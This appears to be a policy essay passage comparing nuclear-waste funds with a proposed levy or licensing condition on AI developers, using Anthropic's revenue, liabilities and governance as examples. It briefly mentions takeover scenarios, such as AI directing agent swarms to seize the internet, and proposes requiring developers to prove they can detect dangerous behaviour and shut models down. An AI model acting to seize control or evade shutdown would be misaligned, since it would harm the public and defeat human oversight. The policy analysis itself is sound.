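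Extinction would leave nobody to compensate. According to Nolan, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. This is one person's judgement, but if he is even roughly right, people alive today have a claim to risk compensation as strong as that of any village below a dam. Paying them would still do nothing for the generations who would never be born.

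A fund could therefore buy protection in all three cases, but it could compensate victims only in cases where some of them survived. The case for protection also wouldn't depend on whether the decision to develop AI had changed who was born, because better security protects whoever is alive at the time.

The risk of extinction also changes when the fund should spend its money. A waste fund grows for decades because its largest bills come late. Any money left unspent when humanity died out would have achieved nothing, so a fund to prevent extinction should spend most of what it collects straight away. It would look more like a research budget than like Sweden's waste fund, which holds shares and bonds.

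### Money that nobody can divert

Sweden's fund owns assets it can sell, while the American fund lent its money to the Treasury. An AI developer's promise to pay later would be less secure than either. Anthropic, for example, has commitments of about $900.9 billion and expects to incur roughly half of that before the end of 2030, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Franzen notes that failing to meet some of its obligations could trigger defaults on other agreements. If a disaster bankrupted the company, the victims would have to compete with its landlords and suppliers for payment.

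The law could solve this by requiring developers to pay an independent trustee in advance. Nothing about AI prevents this, and the companies can raise the money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its share sale alone.

It is less obvious what the trustee should invest in. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion at its listing, so a fund that tracked the stock market would own a lot of AI shares. An AI disaster could sharply reduce their value just as the claims arrived. A leaking waste canister, by contrast, is unlikely to make Swedish shares crash. Government bonds would be safer in an AI slump, but the American waste fund shows that lending to the government can leave later taxpayers to pay the claims.

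The American government would not be a neutral custodian, either. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The two sides were still in court in October. A foundation with its own trustees and few technology shares would probably be safer. Lawmakers could meet this condition, but they can't produce a reliable cost estimate by passing a law.

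### An institution that lasts long enough

Nuclear companies don't last as long as their waste, so the state eventually takes responsibility for it. De Roo points out that the earlier the state does this, the more of the unexpected costs it bears. A 1981 article in the Harvard Law Review proposed that producers stay liable for as long as their waste is dangerous, plus the time needed to discover any injuries. De Roo considers this impossible in practice for long-lived waste. Belgium compromises by having the state take over the fuel on acceptance, while producers stay liable for hidden defects for 50 years after the waste enters the repository.

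Anthropic was five years old when it filed its prospectus. According to Mowshowitz, its founders control it through a special class of share, and they and the employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which shares in the company's governance. The trust will take control once enough founders have left. The people in charge could change completely within a few decades, so the company's present intentions are no guide to what it would do for people in 2200.

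If the worst danger from AI comes in the next few decades, an AI fund might need to last only about as long as Germany's nuclear waste fund, KENFO, is supposed to. According to Mint, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that AI might be only six to 12 months from being able to direct a swarm of agents that seized control of the whole internet.

A nuclear waste repository is designed to work after the institution that built it has gone, but AI can't be sealed up while people still use it every day. The risk continues, so someone would have to keep testing the models and correcting their flaws. An AI disaster could also destroy the institution in charge of the money. Anthropic itself warns that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that "destabilize the geopolitical order". A fund that lasts for decades is realistic, but one that has to protect people for centuries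 would be less dependable than a repository.

### What a levy of 1 per cent would raise

The American waste fee was a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, or 1 per cent of the price of electricity sold at ten cents. A fee of 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue would have raised very different sums at different points in 2026.

| Date | Anthropic's run rate ($ billion a year) | 1 per cent ($ million a year) |
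|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 9 | 90 |
| February 2026 | 14 | 140 |
| April 2026 | 30 | 300 |
| May 2026 | 47 | 470 |
| 30 September 2026 | 71 | 710 |
| 31 October 2026 | 81 | 810 |

The figures up to April come from Willison (2026), the May figure from Fortune (2026), and the last two from NDTV Profit. A run rate is a projection, typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12 (Willison, 2026), so it overstates what a levy would have collected so far. Anthropic's actual revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33.3 billion, so a 1 per cent levy would have raised about $333 million.

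The $810 million a year at the October rate could pay for 810 safety researchers at $1 million each, including the computers they need. That is about four times the $200 million that Anthropic has committed for work with governments on AI's economic and social effects, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. But it would cover only about two weeks of Anthropic's spending on computing, which was $5 billion in the third quarter.

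The levy would build a compensation reserve slowly. Without investment returns or further growth in revenue, it would take 20 years to match the roughly $16 billion available after an American reactor accident, and almost 250 years to reach the $200 billion that Trout suggests as a cap on AI liability. Sweden's proposed waste fees per kilowatt-hour are about three to six times the American fee, though they also pay for dismantling reactors. If the levy were increased by the same multiples, it would raise between $2.5 billion and $5.1 billion a year.

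None of these comparisons shows whether 1 per cent is enough. Riksgälden calculates its fee from the cost of the work. The 1 per cent figure comes instead from an American nuclear waste fee set in 1983, and there is no agreed cost of protection against AI risk to check it against. The levy would raise too much if adequate protection cost $500 million a year, but would cover less than 2 per cent of the cost if it were $50 billion a year.

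Even a generous budget doesn't guarantee results. Suppose the chance of a $10 trillion disaster is 1 in 1,000 each year, an expected loss of $10 billion a year. Spending $810 million would be worth the money if it reduced that chance by a tenth, saving $1 billion a year, but a reduction of a hundredth would save only $100 million. Nobody can currently measure the difference between those two results.

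### Why charge before the cost is known?

The main reason to start anyway is that the money may not be available later. De Roo gives the example of Zion 1 and 2, two reactors near Chicago that closed in 1998 after about 25 years. Since the government had not built a repository, nobody knew what disposing of their fuel would cost, and the reactors were no longer producing electricity to charge for. Customers of the reactors still running would have paid any increase in the waste fee. AI companies replace their models much faster than power companies replace reactors, so there is less time to charge for any one model.

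Guarantees would matter even more for an AI fund than they do for Sweden's waste fund. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Jin in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. A 1 per cent levy on revenue would have added only $100 million to that loss, but payments would stop if the company failed. If a developer had to contribute $10 billion over ten years and went bankrupt after paying $3 billion, a guarantor would have to supply the other $7 billion.

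An AI company's guarantor should be a company that an AI slump wouldn't also ruin. Google, AMD and Broadcom were among a group expected to invest $26 billion in Anthropic around its listing. All three are rich, but they do business in AI, so their guarantees would have the same weakness as those from the parent companies of Sweden's reactor companies.

Regular revision is the other feature worth copying. Sweden changed its fee in every year but one between 2002 and 2010, while the American fee did not change. De Roo also found that recent American reviews tested the fund against different discount rates but not against a higher repository cost. A review of an AI levy would need to question the levy's assumptions about the danger and about what the spending had achieved. Reviews would also need to be frequent, given that Anthropic's run rate rose ninefold in ten months.

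Revising the levy is an attractive way to deal with ignorance. A government could start with a low levy, learn from what it paid for and correct the rate. But revision works much better when mistakes show up. SKB gets quotations from suppliers and finds out what tunnels cost. A government could run a catastrophe fund for decades without learning anything comparable. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 100 each year, the probability of 20 years without one would be 82 per cent. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, that probability would be 99.8 per cent. Two decades without a disaster would therefore be little evidence of whether the levy was high enough.

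### When payment becomes permission

Besides the missing cost estimate and the lack of a proven remedy, a further problem is that people might treat payment as permission to impose the risk. A developer that had paid its 1 per cent could claim to have met its obligation to the people it put at risk. Politicians might agree, especially if the money paid for something popular.

Nuclear law gives some support to this worry. The US Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 provided that reactor owners who paid the fee would have "no further financial obligation" to the government for long-term storage and disposal. Germany's operators likewise made a single payment that freed them from further costs. These settlements were defensible for waste because the state was taking over a defined task, but a similar settlement for AI would release developers from a liability that nobody had been able to estimate.

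Developers would have good reason to want a fixed levy that settled liability claims against them, because it could cost them less than the claims would. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the limits on liability in its contracts will hold up, according to Franzen, and some of its agreements with outside evaluators expose it to uncapped liability for certain claims.

A levy could also give the government a reason to keep the risky activity going. If the government received $810 million a year from one company, it would lose that money by ordering the company to stop. The effect would probably be small at this scale, but it would grow with AI revenue. Tran raises a related concern that compensation schemes backed by public money might encourage companies to take risks and countries to weaken their rules.

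Supporters of a levy can reply that developers are already allowed to create the risk for free, so a charge can hardly make things worse. This is a good answer while governments allow almost any model, but it is much less convincing once a regulator is deciding whether to refuse one. A company with billions of dollars in a public fund would then have an argument for approval unrelated to safety.

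Lawmakers could reduce the problem by stating that payment neither limits liability nor counts in favour of a licence. Sweden already separates payment from safety for its repository, where paying the waste fee doesn't prove that the canisters are safe. But however the law is worded, paying today wouldn't mean that the people living with the risk in 2100 had consented to it.

### A condition modelled on the Stipulation Act

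A government could refuse to allow a risk until the developer had shown how to control it, rather than charge for the risk. Sweden's Stipulation Act did this for new reactors and their waste, and Eson wants something similar for AI.

An AI version might require a developer to show outside experts that it could keep a model secure, detect dangerous behaviour and shut the model down. It would have to do this before a large training run, not just before release, because a model can be dangerous while the developer is using it internally. At present, developers make most of these judgements themselves. Anthropic, for example, says it regularly has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

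Requiring developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they start a risky activity fits the gravest AI risks better than a fund does. It doesn't require anyone to estimate the cost of a catastrophe or keep money safe for a century. Because it applies before the harm occurs, it works the same way whether the danger is lasting harm, a continuing risk or extinction. A developer that cannot meet the requirement doesn't start the activity, whereas under a 1 per cent levy it would pay and go ahead.

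The Stipulation Act demanded "complete safety", which no AI developer can prove about an advanced model, so an equally strict condition for AI would amount to a ban. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar point about compulsory insurance, and calls a complete halt to AI development for lack of it "a pyrrhic victory". But a developer may be unable to buy insurance for a safe model simply because insurers are inexperienced. A developer that can't explain how it would keep control of its model has a problem with the model itself.

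A lenient version has the opposite weakness, because it accepts a plan in place of working safeguards. Swedish reactor owners satisfied the law with a convincing plan decades before anyone built a repository. That was tolerable because spent fuel can be stored safely in pools while engineers work out the details. An advanced AI system might cause harm before its developer finished carrying out the plan, so the developer would need working safeguards from the start.

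Competition between countries is a problem for both approaches, but a bigger one for the condition. A company that pays 1 per cent can easily keep up with foreign competitors, while one that has to wait two years for approval may fall behind. Anthropic warns that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures, and Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down on its own. A condition in one country could still prevent disasters its own companies would have caused, but it would do much more good if the other leading countries adopted it too.

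A government could combine these tools. It could require developers to meet the condition before going ahead, and use a levy to pay for the required testing and for precautions against misuse. Some of the money could also go into a reserve for survivors. The order matters. Sweden passed the Stipulation Act in 1977 and the law creating its waste fee in 1981, by which time the power companies had spent several years working out how to dispose of the fuel and SKB could begin to estimate the cost.
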